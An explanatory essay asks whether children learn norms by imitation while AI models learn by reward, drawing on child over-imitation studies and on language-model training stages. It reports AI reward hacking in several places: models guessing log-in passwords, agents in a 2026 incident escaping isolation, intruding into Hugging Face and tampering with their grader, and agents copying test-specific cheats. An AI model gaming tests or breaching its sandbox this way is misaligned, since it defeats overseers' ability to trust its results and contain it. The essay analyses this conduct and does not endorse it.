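# Do children imitate while AI is trained by reward? How far the contrast holds

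## How children and AI models learn, and the contrast in question

Children and AI models both come to follow norms, the shared standards of acceptable behaviour that a group enforces. A common view is that they do so in opposite ways, children by imitating the people around them and AI models by repeating whatever has earned a high score, or reward. People use this contrast to argue that children come to hold norms for their own sake, whereas an AI model learns only what earns reward.

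Queueing illustrates both sides of the contrast. A four-year-old in a bakery sees adults join the end of the line and does the same, though nobody rewards her for it. After queueing often enough, she does it even when no parent is nearby, and she may well object when somebody else pushes in. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, might run programs on a shared computer where jobs wait their turn. If its developers grade it only on whether its job finishes before a deadline, it might try falsely marking the job as urgent during training so that it runs first. When the job finishes on time, the attempt scores well, and training makes similar attempts more likely. If the developers deducted points for false claims of urgency, training would favour waiting instead. A defender of the contrast would reply that the model had still learned only which behaviour scores well.

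The contrast concerns each learner's disposition, a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, including unobserved ones. A child who treats waiting as simply what one does should wait even when nobody is looking, whereas a model that waits because waiting scored well may stop wherever the score no longer depends on it. AI developers have a version of this worry. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, says that Claude should avoid clearly unethical actions because it has "internalized good values", and not merely because Anthropic approves. It adds that imposed values seem likely to be brittle. Anthropic also compares shaping Claude to raising a child, though it notes that it has much more influence over Claude than a parent has over a child, and a commercial incentive as well.

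The argument makes two claims. The first is that children learn by imitation while AI models are trained by reward. The second is that how a learner acquired a norm determines how firmly it keeps to that norm, and why. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second.

### Imitation learning and reinforcement learning

A learning mode is how a learner changes, either by copying examples of behaviour or by receiving rewards for its own behaviour. Both modes change the learner's policy, which is the probability that it takes each action in each situation.

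Imitation learning means learning to act as a demonstrator did. For an AI model, this means raising the probability of the demonstrator's output. The learner doesn't have to try anything out, and nobody has to judge whether the demonstration was good, so bad habits are as easy to copy as good ones.

In reinforcement learning (RL) the learner tries actions and makes the better-rated ones more likely. It needs no demonstrator. It does need a source of ratings, and it can strengthen only what the learner happens to try. Psychologists and computer scientists often describe the process with a short rule:

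Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the reward the learner expects from an action, and r is the reward it then receives. The difference r − Q is the reward prediction error, which is positive when the reward is larger than expected and negative when it is smaller. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much one experience changes the expectation. At 0 the expectation stays the same, and at 1 it becomes the latest reward, whatever came before. The arrow means that the value on the right replaces the old Q.

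Bolenz, Reiter and Eppinger (2017), in *Developmental Changes in Learning*, work through a case in which someone expects a reward of 0.6 and gets 1, a prediction error of 0.4. The same numbers suit the bakery. Say the child expects 0.6 units of approval for waiting, and a shopkeeper's warm smile is worth 1. With α = 0.25 her expectation rises to 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. If nobody reacts the next time, r is 0 and the expectation drops to 0.7 + 0.25 × (0 − 0.7) = 0.525. (The fuller version in Bolenz and colleagues' review adds to r whatever reward the learner expects from its next action. That term is zero when nothing follows.)

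Most models of this kind convert expected rewards into choices with the softmax function, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's expected reward and β sets how strongly differences in expected reward affect behaviour. Suppose pushing in has an expected reward of 0.4 and β is 5. When one smile raises the expected reward of waiting from 0.6 to 0.7, the probability that the child waits rises from about 73% to about 82%, so her policy has changed without anyone showing her what to do.

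The rule allows r to be any kind of reward, including food, money, a passed test, or a social reward such as approval, attention, inclusion or affection. In *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, Lockwood and Klein-Flügge (2020) count the difference between expecting another person to like you and finding out whether they do as a social prediction error. The rule also has some biological support, since brief bursts of activity in the midbrain's dopamine neurons behave much like r − Q.

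### The stages of training a language model

Developers train language models through both imitation and reward, at different stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into pretraining, which gives a model broad knowledge, and post-training, which refines it for use. Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning and one or more kinds of reinforcement learning.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of mostly human text. Given "She went to the back of the", it assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make the token the writer actually used more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that token's probability. If the writer's next word was "queue" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2,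 the error is 1.61. Raising the probability to 0.25 cuts the error to 1.39. This is imitation learning, with the writers as demonstrators, and their text includes people describing norms, obeying them, complaining about them and breaking them. The three open models in *Structure Over Scale* (2026) were trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens (Apertus 8B), 15.6 trillion (Llama 3.1 8B) and 36 trillion (Qwen 3 8B).

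Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on example answers that the developers choose. The model still learns by imitation, and the method is nearly the same as in pretraining. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents the whole post-training, at Amazon, of a model that another developer had pretrained. The SFT collection held about 9 million examples. The team excluded users' messages, system instructions and the output of software tools from the training signal, so the model learned to imitate only the assistant's text, which came to 27 billion tokens. Language models can also write the demonstrations used at this stage. Several of the public datasets in the Amazon collection contain answers that other language models wrote, and Anthropic explains in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude uses the constitution to construct synthetic training data, including conversations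 to which the document might be relevant.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the better-scored answers more likely. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) explains that the reward model scores the whole response without seeing a reference answer, and that a penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. The model is learning by reinforcement, even though the reward stands in for human opinion. In a variant called AI feedback, a language model does the judging, often against a written list of criteria. Chang and colleagues used such a judge to train their model to follow instructions.

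In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program or an answer key, rather than opinion, determines whether the result is right. For programming tasks in C++, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes compiling the model's program, running it against tests written for the problem, and giving a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. *Where and What to Reward?* explains that RLHF and RLVR both optimize a policy but differ in the reward. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), Mellum 2's reinforcement learning stage used RLVR alone because every task in the training set could be checked automatically, which avoided the noise of a reward model.

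Language models do not usually keep a separate Q for every possible answer, but a common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), uses something close to the prediction error. The model writes several answers to one question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two answers out of eight pass the check, the average is 0.25. A passing answer is 0.75 above the average and becomes more likely, while a failing one is 0.25 below and becomes less likely. (Standard GRPO also rescales these differences by the spread of rewards in the group.) The average serves the same purpose as Q in the child's case, as the standard for judging whether a result is good or bad. If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Chang and colleagues dropped questions their model already solved and,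 in most stages, those it never solved.

The order of these stages varies. Chang and colleagues ran SFT first, then reinforcement learning on reasoning and coding, then on instructions, then on longer tasks with software tools, and RLHF last. They put the rewards they considered easiest to game near the end, so the model had less time to learn to exploit them. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) follows a similar plan, with RLVR as the main reinforcement stage and RLHF after it. For Nemotron 3.5, however, NVIDIA ran the two together and sent each answer to whichever checker or reward model suited the task.

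On-policy distillation, a recent training stage, does not fit neatly into either imitation or learning from reward. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained separate expert models in fields such as mathematics and coding, each with SFT and then RL, and used on-policy distillation to merge them into a single student model. The student writes its own text, as in RL, but it is trained to match the probabilities that the expert models assign to that text, which makes the procedure a kind of imitation.

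Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one commercial model, supports most of this outline. The company pretrained the model on internet text, other datasets and synthetic data, then put it through "post-training and fine-tuning". Its crowd workers select preferred answers, among other tasks, and its reinforcement learning uses both language-model graders and fixed checks. The card's overview of training does not list SFT as a separate stage. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 5, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and includes preference data for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) describes the same sequence of pretraining and "substantial post-training" for three later models, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

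The system card also describes a real case similar to the queue-jumping program. A small share of the training tasks opened on a log-in screen for which the model had no password, and the grading favoured attempts that guessed common passwords. Such guessing is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what the developers meant to encourage. Anthropic then built a test from other computer environments without this flaw, and every Claude model it tested tried to guess the log-in details in every run.

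### Positions on the contrast

The first position is that the contrast holds. Its defenders cite evidence that children copy others, including experiments in which young children learn and enforce rules that nobody rewarded them for following. They hold that reward is the decisive influence on AI models.

The second reverses the contrast: approval and disapproval train people all their lives, while a language model gets most of its behaviour from predicting what humans wrote.

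On the third view, children and AI models both learn from imitation and reward, and calling either one an "imitator" or a "reward learner" describes only one part of a longer process.

If the third view is even partly right, the difference between a child and a model may lie in something other than the learning mode. One candidate is reward design, the choice of what gets rewarded. A grader may check only that the job finished on time, whereas a parent may respond to how the child behaved, why she did it and how the person she pushed past felt. Another is feedback density, how much corrective information a learner gets per action or per unit of time. This could differ greatly between a child whom adults correct in the middle of an act and a model that receives a single score after hours of work. The last is optimization strength, how far training pushes a learner towards whatever scores best.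 A flaw in the reward that does little harm under weak optimization can dominate behaviour under strong optimization.

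## The case that children learn norms by imitation and AI learns what is rewarded

Few researchers defend the whole contrast, so the case for it has to combine separate work on children and AI. Psychologists made the case about children, mostly before large language models existed, and people who worry about reward in AI often make no claim about how children learn. The combined argument is that children copy adults even when copying earns them nothing, treat some of what they copy as a rule, and hold other people to it. It also holds that a model trained on outcomes moves towards whatever is rewarded and, when it does copy, fails to separate a group's rules from its members' habits.

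### Copying that earns nothing

Children copy even actions that do nothing to achieve the visible goal. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) called this over-imitation in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, and tried hard to prevent it. They showed 63 children aged three to five an adult taking a toy dinosaur out of familiar containers and adding useless steps, such as tapping the side of a plastic jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. He asked the children which actions had been necessary, and praised them warmly for picking out the useless ones. He then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent puzzle object, again with a useless step. He told the child to get the turtle out however they liked, and left the room.

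The children copied the adult's useless steps even though most of their training discouraged copying. Lyons and colleagues compared these children with 62 others of the same age who had never watched the adult open the puzzle objects. Watching him multiplied the odds that a child would operate the useless mechanism by about 147 for one object, 22 for another and 5 for the third. The children who were best at spotting useless steps during training copied as much as the rest.

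The experimenters then told each child that the study was over. An adult who seemed to be in a hurry asked for help checking whether an assistant had put the turtles back. For two of the three objects, the children copied as often as before. For the third, they still worked the useless mechanism four times as often as children who had never seen it used. In a separate group of 29, the adult warned that he might do something "silly and extra" and told the children to do only what they had to. They copied about as often as children who had received no warning.

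This is good evidence that copying can start without a reward. The only social reward in the procedure was praise for noticing useless steps, and on a child's first attempt the useless step had never earned her anything. The follow-up is weaker evidence, because by then many children had performed the useless step and got the turtle. A learner driven by reward might also have kept the step.

It is less clear that the children had learned a norm. Lyons and colleagues thought the children had misunderstood the mechanism, automatically treating everything the adult did on purpose as a cause of the turtle's release. They tested this with an object in two halves. The adult did something useless to one half and something useful to the other. The odds that children copied the useless action were about five times as high when a connector joined the halves as when a gap separated them. With the gap,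 children worked the useless mechanism no more than children who had not watched the adult. If children copied only to be sociable, the gap should not have affected their copying.

Kenward, Karlsson and Persson (2011) disputed this explanation in *Over-imitation is better explained by norm learning than by distorted causal learning*. When they asked five-year-olds about the actions, most did not describe the useless one as necessary, although most did describe a comparable action as necessary when it was. The children were unsure what the useless action was for. Kenward (2012) then had 48 three- and five-year-olds watch an adult perform a task with a useless step, after which a puppet left the step out. Most of the children protested, some even after the puppet had reached the goal. A child who thought the step caused the result should have dropped that belief once the puppet succeeded without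 it.

Other evidence favours norms over confusion. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) found that an account based on norms fitted their results well, while causal confusion and a wish to bond with the adult did not. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, 62% of the children over-imitated at least once, and those who copied an action rated it as more irrational than did those who left it out. Adults over-imitate too. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo, and a confederate posing as a visitor opened it with some useless steps. Most of the children and most of the adults who saw this reproduced every useless step. They did not know they were in an experiment, so a wish to please the experimenter cannot explain the copying.

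### Rules that children enforce

Copying an odd action doesn't show that a child believes everyone ought to do it. Better evidence comes from children who object when someone else acts differently, since they usually gain nothing by objecting. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, looked for such objections in 64 three-year-olds. An adult did something arbitrary with unfamiliar objects, such as pushing a block across a board with a suction head until it fell into a gutter. He never said that this was how to do it. The child had a turn, and then a puppet called Max reached the same result in another way, for example by tilting the board so that the block slid down.

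Half the children saw an adult who seemed to recognise the objects and know what people did with them, while the other half saw one who looked puzzled and seemed to make the action up. Within each half, the adult either performed for the child, using the child's name and making eye contact, or worked alone at another table while the child happened to be watching.

Children protested against Max in an average of 2.47 of the four tasks when the adult had seemed to know the objects, compared with 1.13 when he had seemed to improvise. In the first group, 29 of the 32 children protested at least once, compared with 17 of 32 in the second. Eye contact and the use of the child's name had no detectable effect, which suggests that three-year-olds can learn a rule from an adult who isn't trying to teach them.

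Schmidt and colleagues looked separately at tasks in which the child had copied the adult fully. Children protested in 70% of those tasks when he had seemed to know the objects, against 42% when he had seemed to improvise. The researchers limited the comparison to these tasks because children also copied more faithfully when the adult seemed knowledgeable, so perhaps the children simply objected to anyone who did something different from what they had just done.

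The measure is somewhat broad, because it counted remarks such as "It does not go like this!" but also plain commands such as "Take the thing!", which a child might use without a rule in mind. Warm-up tasks had also shown the children that Max made mistakes and that they could step in, but every child had the same warm-up, so it cannot explain why the adult's manner made a difference.

The experiment cannot show how the children came to treat confident adults this way. Each child had already had three years of approval and correction. A single demonstration may have been enough to teach a new rule only because earlier rewards had taught the child that adults who seem confident are worth copying.

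### What reward changes

Albert Bandura's experiment with an inflatable "Bobo doll" separated learning an action from performing it. In *Influence of Models' Reinforcement Contingencies on the Acquisition of Imitative Responses* (1965), 66 nursery-school children watched a film of an adult attacking the doll in unusual ways. Some saw the adult receive treats and praise, some saw him punished, and some saw no consequences. Each child then spent ten minutes in a room with a similar doll and other toys, and those who had seen the punishment copied fewer attacks. The experimenter then offered stickers and juice for every action the child could reproduce, and the differences between the three groups disappeared.

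So the children who had held back had learned the attacks about as well as the others, just by watching. The consequences had changed what they were willing to do. This supports the contrast, because they learned without being rewarded for their own behaviour. But their conduct did follow reward, which weakens the contrast, because conduct is what people around a child see. A girl who waits her turn in the bakery may have learned to queue by watching and still do it only because it is rewarded. The film also showed aggression, which most adults would discourage, so the experiment shows how children learn behaviour in general but provides little evidence about norms.

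Some psychologists give reward a much larger role. FeldmanHall, Son and Heffner (2018), in *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action*, conclude that people probably learn moral norms through a reinforcement mechanism. Copying may also be rewarding in itself to a child, which would make imitation and learning from reward harder to separate than Bandura's result suggests.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich suggests why humans might need to copy a practice before they understand it. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes how Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, then leave the fibre and starch for two days before baking. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but the remaining cyanide could poison people over many years. A cook who tried skipping steps would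 save hours of work and notice nothing wrong.

A simple reward learner would do badly here. Skipping a step saves labour immediately, so the learner would come to expect more reward from skipping it. The harm comes years later, and the cook would be unlikely to trace it to the step she left out. Copying the whole procedure from older relatives avoids this problem if earlier generations kept what worked. Lyons and colleagues make a related argument about tools, whose workings children often cannot discover by inspection. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (2025) extends the cultural argument to children who copy practices they don't understand.

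Henrich also applies the idea to norms. Pregnant women in Fiji avoid certain reef fish that can carry dangerous toxins, though few of them give the toxins as the reason for the taboo. The argument shows that faithful copying could be useful, but not that every child relies on it. Nor does it show that copied rules are good, because a community can pass on a harmful custom just as faithfully.

### Why a reward for outcomes favours whatever passes

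When AI training checks only outcomes, it can reward a dishonest shortcut over honest work, because the reward doesn't depend on how the model passed. Suppose a coding model's honest solutions pass the tests 40% of the time, while code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers passes 90% of the time. If training gives 1 point for a pass and 0 for a failure, the expected rewards are 0.4 and 0.9. A learner that chooses between the two approaches using the softmax function with β = 5 would take the shortcut about 92% of the time. GRPO also favours the shortcut, since it gives two passing answers to the same question the same credit however they passed.

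The developers could add such a term. If reviewers caught half of the shortcuts and deducted 1 point each time, the shortcut's expected reward would fall to 0.4 and the learner would choose the two methods equally often. If they caught fewer, it would prefer the shortcut again. So the argument shows that a developer who wants honest code has to reward honesty in some form and be able to detect its absence, but it doesn't prove that reward learning must produce cheating. The model must also try the shortcut at least occasionally.

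*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model borrowed from evolution. Many copies of an agent face the same choice between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards one of the two. Copies that chose the rewarded action reproduce, and the others disappear. Suppose a training environment rewards only finished tasks, but a tenth of the copies in each generation put conduct first. Only 90% of each generation then reproduces, and after 20 generations the population is about 12% as large as one that always chose the task.

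The ruthless population does badly in other environments. If one rewards the other action in a fifth of generations, the whole population dies the first time this happens. Brennan and colleagues find that a population grows fastest in the long run when it chooses each action as often as the environment rewards it, here 80% and 20%. They then argue that an agent can learn such a balance from rewards that humans supply, which they call socialization. Their argument supports the claim that AI learns what is rewarded, but they reject the conclusion people often draw from it, that reward cannot teach norms. Their mathematics describes idealised agents, and their experiments used small neural networks. They do not claim that these networks learn in the same way as commercial language models.

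An incident from the summer of 2026 shows how far real agents can go in pursuing a score. According to Brennan and colleagues, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a cybersecurity task, each in a computing environment meant to be isolated. The agents found an internal software registry that all of them could reach and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an intrusion into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Independent investigators found that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. They also found that some agents refused or held back, and some helped others without any benefit to themselves.

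The incident is a case of reward hacking, but Brennan and colleagues point out that it does not establish how the agents acquired this behaviour. Anthropic's log-in case is more closely linked to training, because the grading there had favoured guessed passwords. Neither case shows that a model learns only from reward. The score on that task alone does not easily explain why some agents helped one another without getting anything in return.

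### The objection that models imitate too

One objection is that a language model's early training consists mostly of predicting what people wrote. If children learn their norms by copying, models should learn some norms that way too.

One reply is that a model imitates conversations without taking part in them. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) make this point about pretraining in *From Model Training to Model Raising*. They argue that pretraining produces a mixture of the characters of everyone who contributed text, and that later training adds values only on the surface. They propose to raise a model more like a child, by rewriting its training text as the experiences of a single "I" that talks to teachers and relatives and encounters simple ideas before difficult ones.

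Aydin and colleagues come close to claiming that children learn norms by imitation while AI learns what is rewarded, but they stop short of it. They think that a model absorbs most of its patterns of reasoning, and its first values, during pretraining. They object to which text the model copies and when developers introduce values, so they want better imitation and do not ask for less reward. Their proposal is also untested, since the essay reports no experiment comparing a "raised" model with an ordinary one.

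Another reply is that models copy indiscriminately. A child who sees an adult hum while queueing may learn that queueing is compulsory and humming isn't. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could make that kind of distinction when they joined a group with an unfamiliar rule.

The agents debated difficult multiple-choice questions. Two "background" agents running GPT-5-nano started with the group's norm, and a newcomer running the smaller model Gemma-3 4B started without it. There were 48 possible norms, all arbitrary. The researchers adapted 38 from rules like those in an existing test of instruction-following, such as including a star symbol or ending with a farewell, and built the other 10 around made-up words, such as writing "velmish" in place of "a". These were unlikely to be norms in the training text, so the newcomer had to work them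 out from the group instead of remembering them.

If the newcomer's message followed the norm, the others shared their answers and reasoning, which improved the newcomer's accuracy. If the message broke the norm, they replied only "No response" and never explained what was wrong, much as people may turn away from someone rude without giving a reason. The newcomer mostly watched at first and gradually took a larger part over 50 questions, each with three rounds of debate.

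In the simplest version, the newcomer had only a memory of the last ten debates. Its accuracy stayed below 30%, much lower than when the group shared reasoning unconditionally, and it rarely followed the norm. Using a frontier model such as Claude Sonnet did not solve the problem. The newcomer had an incentive to learn the rule and examples of agents following it, but these were not enough.

Wynn and colleagues then added a separate step, which they call a normative module, in which a language model edits the newcomer's message to fit the group. One version edited directly from past conversations, and another first wrote down the rule it inferred. A third kept estimates of what each agent believed about the norm. The fourth compared messages the group had accepted with those it had met with silence.

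These modules helped a great deal, but how much depended on the model and the norm. The newcomer's messages followed the norm about 69% of the time with Gemma 4 31B in the module and about 35% with GPT-5-nano. Small insertions, such as a symbol, were easiest, and rules that required an exact number of words or paragraphs were among the hardest. Some differences look arbitrary. With Qwen3 8B editing directly, messages began with the made-up word "gramblix" 62% of the time when that was the norm, but an otherwise identical rule for "zorbax" was followed less than 2% of the time. A learner that understood the idea of an opening word should not do so much worse with one word than with the other.

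### Rules and quirks

The next experiment gave individual background agents quirks, which were habits that the group did not enforce. The norm might be to include a smiley face, while one agent also wrote everything in lower case. Newcomers that followed the norm more often also copied more quirks, and many copied the quirks more often than they followed the norm. In one case the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the description the module wrote also required a star and the words "side" and "velmish", which were only quirks.

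The instructions may explain part of this. The module that edited directly was instructed to make each message consistent with the patterns in past conversations, so a model that obeyed would copy the quirks along with the norm. This explanation applies less to the module that compared accepted and rejected messages, which was instructed to find the smallest rule that explained the difference. That module and the one that tracked beliefs copied fewer quirks, but both still copied some. In one example, the comparing module missed a star symbol that the group required and settled on "velmish" instead.

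Wynn and colleagues then limited the newcomer to 200 words and told both it and its module about the limit. They also gave the background agents long-winded quirks, such as opening with a sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps, so that copying these would use up the newcomer's words. A selective learner would have followed the norm without copying the quirks. Instead, accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly every combination of model and module. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the earlier tests, both fell by more than half.

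The paper concludes that the models kept copying the quirks even though doing so hurt their own performance. The evidence is indirect because it rests on changes in accuracy and norm-following. Copied sonnets would use up the space for an answer, but long displays from the other agents might also have hidden the norm or distracted the newcomer, even if it copied fewer of them.

Preschoolers seem to handle such costs better. Keupp and colleagues (2016), in *Rational over-imitation*, found that children copied useless actions less when doing so had a material cost. Wynn and colleagues rely on this result for their comparison. They argue that children copy odd actions because they infer that the actions are norms, and copy them less when they have a reason to. On this view, models over-imitate because they fail to make this kind of inference.

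Children can be selective about what they copy, but how an adult frames the task affects whether they are. Zhao et al. (2023) found that children kept copying despite significant material costs when the adult had presented the actions as serving a goal. Lyons and colleagues explicitly warned children about silly extra steps, but the children still copied them.

Children and models are also judged by different standards. Wynn and colleagues mark a model down for treating an agent's personal habit as a rule of the group. The three-year-olds in Schmidt and colleagues' experiment watched one adult push a block with a suction head, saw nobody enforce anything, and told a puppet off for doing it differently. By the standard applied to the models, the children also seem to have made an error. A fairer comparison would let children watch several adults who shared one enforced practice and had quirks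 of their own, and then see which actions the children copied and defended. The models would still look worse in one respect, because the newcomer with only a memory failed to learn many simple rules even after dozens of examples.

### Agents that copy cheating

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a case in which copying and reward favor the same behavior. In 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models, agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected the wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code that singled out particular test inputs and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly.

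Agents running the model gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then placed them in teams where they could see a shared record of their teammates' code, and an automatic check marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, gpt-4.1 cheated 9% of the time when the record held no accepted cheat and 86% of the time when it held one, while the rate for gpt-5.6-terra rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

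A defender of the contrast can argue that these agents were following the score. One experiment used single agents without teammates and told them that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests. Of these agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty team record and were not told this. Agents also copied the same cheat much more often when the record marked it as accepted than when it was marked as rejected or had no verdict. The stated rule was identical throughout, so information about what would pass seems to have influenced the agents more than the rule did.

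But approval cannot explain all of the copying, because most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the agents that then saw them also cheated. Vaid suggests that a teammate's cheat may serve as a method as well as permission, since it shows the agent code that passes a test honest code cannot pass. Agents also copied a cheat more often when it appeared as a teammate's work (84 of 84) than when it appeared as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84).

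The study also doesn't show a clear difference between models and people. Vaid predicted the results from research on humans, who also break a rule more readily after seeing others break it and get away with it. The agents also responded to disapproval. In an experiment without acceptance labels, a warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents. After the system had accepted a cheat, the same kind of warning had much less effect, and 82% still cheated. A person who joins an office where everyone pads their expenses might behave in much the same way, and that wouldn't prove that she had never learned anything by imitation.

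### What copying during use leaves open

Neither Vaid nor Wynn and colleagues trained the models they tested. The agents copied from text in their context while their weights stayed fixed, whereas imitation in pretraining or SFT changes the weights. A model could be poor at working out an unfamiliar group's rule from ten conversations and still have learned many ordinary norms from trillions of tokens.

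Vaid's own results show that copying during use can be short-lived. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate of cheating was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, where cheating spread between neighbours on one problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat would have a lasting effect if it entered a training set.

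It is equally hard to infer a model's training from its behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5's refusal to cheat might come from the examples it imitated, the rewards it received, or both. Vaid also tested only one Anthropic model, and another study that Vaid cites ranked the developers' models differently. In that study, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' reward hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

To test the contrast, researchers would have to start with identical copies of a model, teach one a norm through demonstrations and another through rewards for the same conduct, and then compare them in situations where nothing indicated that a reward would follow. The experiments on children have a similar gap, because Schmidt and colleagues could choose what a child saw during the experiment but could not control the three years before it.

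## The case that humans learn from reward and language models imitate

Some researchers think the usual contrast is backwards, and that people learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions while language models copy people. These researchers all describe language models as imitators, but they differ over children. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning, denies that imitation is a basic form of learning. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like a human brain, accepts that people copy one another but thinks that reward makes them want to. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues think that children are good imitators who can also discover new things by experimenting, which they doubt that models can do.

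Sutton thinks imitation is the wrong starting point for building intelligence, whereas Byrnes thinks it is the main reason current models are fairly kind. Gopnik and her colleagues compare models to writing and libraries, which pass on what people already know.

### Sutton and Patel on how infants learn

Sutton set out his view in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He holds that a learner acts, sees what happens and adjusts, whereas a language model learns from records of what people did in particular situations. Sutton argues that ordinary life doesn't supply such records. An infant waves her hands and moves her eyes, but nobody shows her which muscles to use. She may want to copy a sound she has just heard, but she has no example of the movements that produce it. Sutton concluded that "there's no basic animal learning process called imitation", only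 processes for prediction and for trial and error.

Patel objected that children do copy. He said they try to shape their mouths as their mothers do, repeat words before they understand them, and later learn skills such as hunting from the people around them. When Sutton said that normal life never contains examples of what to do, Patel asked whether school was a counterexample. Sutton withdrew the word "never" but replied that formal schooling comes late and is an exception, and that squirrels learn about the world without it.

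Patel then brought up Joseph Henrich, the anthropologist who described the preparation of bitter manioc. Henrich makes a similar argument about seal hunting in the Arctic. A hunter has to make the bait, find the seal and prepare the meat without poisoning anyone. No one could work out the whole procedure by reasoning, so young hunters have to copy their elders, perhaps with small adjustments. Sutton, who had earlier described language as a thin veneer, said he saw it the same way but called such copying "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning".

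This concession matters a great deal for norms. Sutton was trying to explain what people have in common with squirrels, and said that what sets humans apart deserves less attention. Queueing, table manners and rules about whom to greet first are among the things that set humans apart, so someone could accept everything he says about infants and still believe that children learn norms mostly by copying.

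His account of infants has some support. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) note that babies don't at first try to walk as adults do. They roll, crawl, stand and take a few wobbling steps, improving by trial and error. Their early babbling doesn't resemble the speech around them, and children with hearing loss also babble.

But infants also learn a lot before they can do much. At six months they can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, and by nine months they have specialised in human faces. Between six and twelve months they become better at hearing the sounds of their native language and worse at hearing foreign ones. Dupoux and colleagues class this as learning from observation, along with the training that teaches a language model to predict text. Sutton could reply that this is prediction, not imitation, since hearing a sound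 more sharply is different from saying it. Even so, infants' early learning looks closer to pretraining than his contrast suggests.

Sutton's account of language models leaves something out too. He said that they have no goal and no way to tell whether they have said the right thing. That is a fair description of pretraining, but RLHF and RLVR do rate what a model says. Patel pointed out that a model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and so seemed to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton allowed that a model could have such a goal in mathematics, but thought the physical world was different because a learner has to discover the consequences of its actions there. (Patel also suggested that predicting the next token is a kind of reinforcement learning over a very short horizon, and later argued more fully that the two learning modes are continuous.)

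### Byrnes on observation and behaviour

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) makes a point similar to Sutton's about missing examples, but more precise. A pretrained model writes by drawing each word from the probabilities it learned for predicting human text, so predicting what a person would write and writing it are the same operation. Byrnes calls this the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior".

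In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that imitation in the pretraining sense is impossible for humans and animals, because hearing a word and saying it involve different signals. A child who predicts her mother's next word is predicting sounds. To say the word herself, she has to send commands to her larynx and mouth, and getting better at predicting the sounds doesn't automatically improve those commands.

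People do copy one another, so something else must connect what they observe to what they do. Byrnes says that people copy because they want to, consciously or not, and that this desire always comes ultimately from reward signals in the brain. Those signals reflect innate social drives as well as things like hunger and pain.

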